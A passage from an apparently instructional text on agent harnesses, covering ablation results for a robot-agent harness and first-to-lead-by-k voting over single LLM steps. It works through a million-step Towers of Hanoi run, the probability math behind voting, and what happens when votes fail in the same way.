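| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 36.0 / 33.1 | 34.4 / 37.8 | 65.4 / 39.2 | 30.0 / 17.0 | 43.3 / 32.2 |
| Without recovery | 38.0 / 34.6 | 34.4 / 42.2 | 21.5 / 27.7 | 29.0 / 18.0 | 30.0 / 30.4 |
| Without evidence memory | 36.0 / 31.5 | 17.8 / 33.3 | 64.6 / 40.0 | 23.0 / 16.0 | 37.9 / 30.9 |
| Without loop-breaking | 22.0 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 38.5 / 23.9 | 18.0 / 11.0 | 25.7 / 20.4 |
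| None of the three (plain loop) | 13.0 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 30.0 | 20.8 / 26.2 | 9.0 / 13.0 | 14.8 / 21.1 |

The recovery part helped mainly when something had gone wrong. Without it, the robot completed 28 of the 130 recovery tasks in BEHAVIOR, down from 85 and about the same as with the plain loop. Removing it made little difference on other tasks.

Evidence memory mattered most on inspection tasks. Removing it lowered the number completed from 31 to 16 out of 90 in BEHAVIOR, but only from 34 to 30 in ProcTHOR, a drop that could be due to chance.

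Loop-breaking improved every type of task. Without it, the harness's other two parts did slightly worse in ProcTHOR than the plain loop. Each task allowed only 24 to 48 model decisions, and the trajectories show robots using them up by repeatedly exploring and checking without moving anything. Wei and colleagues also saw this with the plain loop, but suspect the harness's memory and checks can make it worse. A harness that encourages an agent to check its work may therefore also need a rule that makes the agent act.

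The separate effects can't be added together. In BEHAVIOR, removing the three parts one at a time lowered performance by 17.6, 13.3 and 5.5 points, or 36.4 in total, but adding the whole harness to the plain loop raised it by only 28.6 points. The parts must partly depend on one another. For example, recovery can't help if the robot uses up its decisions before it attempts the action.

These results are good evidence about one model on tasks with planned faults, but they may not apply to stronger models. Wei and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra with the harness from the full comparison because the gains were limited and the cost was much higher. They also designed the harness in response to failures on this benchmark, though it improved the choice of the next action on recordings from real robots as well.

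### Voting on a million single steps

A harness can also try to catch errors before they take effect, by asking the model for each step several times and carrying out only the answer that wins a vote. Voting repeats the model call but not the action, so the repeated calls can't cause a duplicate payment.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Reasoning models working alone had failed with more than about six disks.

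The researchers gave each move to a separate model call. The prompt contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and a complete procedure:

1. If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model had to return the next move and the resulting positions, which the harness passed to the next call. For each step, the harness collected answers until one led every other by k votes. With k = 3, voting ends if the first three answers match. If one of those three is wrong, the right answer needs at least four votes to lead by three.

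To see why this works, suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is independently right with probability p. Consider any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right and wrong vote gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The odds of the right answer winning are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k to 1, and its probability of winning is

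1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every time, so its probability of success is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s).

The table applies these formulas to a million steps, with 99% accuracy on each vote.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Success over a million steps | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1.0 |
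| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the required lead from 3 votes to 4 adds one vote per step and about a third to the cost, and raises the probability of success from 36% to 99%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so at this accuracy a task ten times as long needs a lead at most one vote larger.

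In the experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. Its error rate was around 0.1% for answers of normal length. By the formula, a lead of 3 gives at least a 95% chance of success if the error rate stays below about 0.37%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

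Besides voting, splitting the task into single steps also matters, because two calls that each had to produce many moves would rarely agree on all of them. At 99% accuracy per move and the same required vote lead, the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much with calls of 100 moves as with single-move calls, and about 23,000 times as much with calls of 1,000 moves.

### When the votes are wrong together

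The formula assumes that votes are independent, which was only roughly true. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step had an error in both. But in the full experiment, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independence would predict. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

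Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the printed examples of its two wrong answers, the model made the same mistake, reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and so moving disk 13 instead of disk 2. The harness counted them as different answers only because the resulting positions were written differently. The right answer needed a lead of 3 over each wrong answer to win, so if all 18 votes went to these three answers, it finished at most two votes ahead of the wrong ones combined. In that case, if the harness had compared only the moves, the right move would not yet have won, and the wrong one might have. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) also finds that the outcome of a vote depends on how often the same wrong answer recurs.

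Voting also requires steps whose answers the harness can compare. It can check whether two puzzle moves match, but two replies to a customer can differ in wording and both be right. Choosing k requires an estimate of accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues could measure accuracy because they knew the right move at every step, but few jobs in a shop or an office have known right answers to check against.

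Finally, the plan has to be correct, because voting on the steps can't fix a wrong one. If the plan has a 20% chance of being wrong, as assumed earlier, the chance of success can't exceed 80%. The puzzle experiment gave the procedure in every prompt, so it tested only execution, as the running-total experiments did.

The harness could also hold votes on the plan. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on multiplication, with the model voting on how to split each problem as well as on the answers. The system got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But voting on a decision helps only if the right choice is the most common one. Suppose the refund policy is confusing, and 60% of model calls wrongly conclude that the shop owes the customer £78, while 40% correctly conclude £18. With a single call, the shop pays the wrong amount 60% of the time. By the same formula,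 requiring a lead of 3 votes raises that to 77%, and requiring a lead of 10 raises it to 98%.
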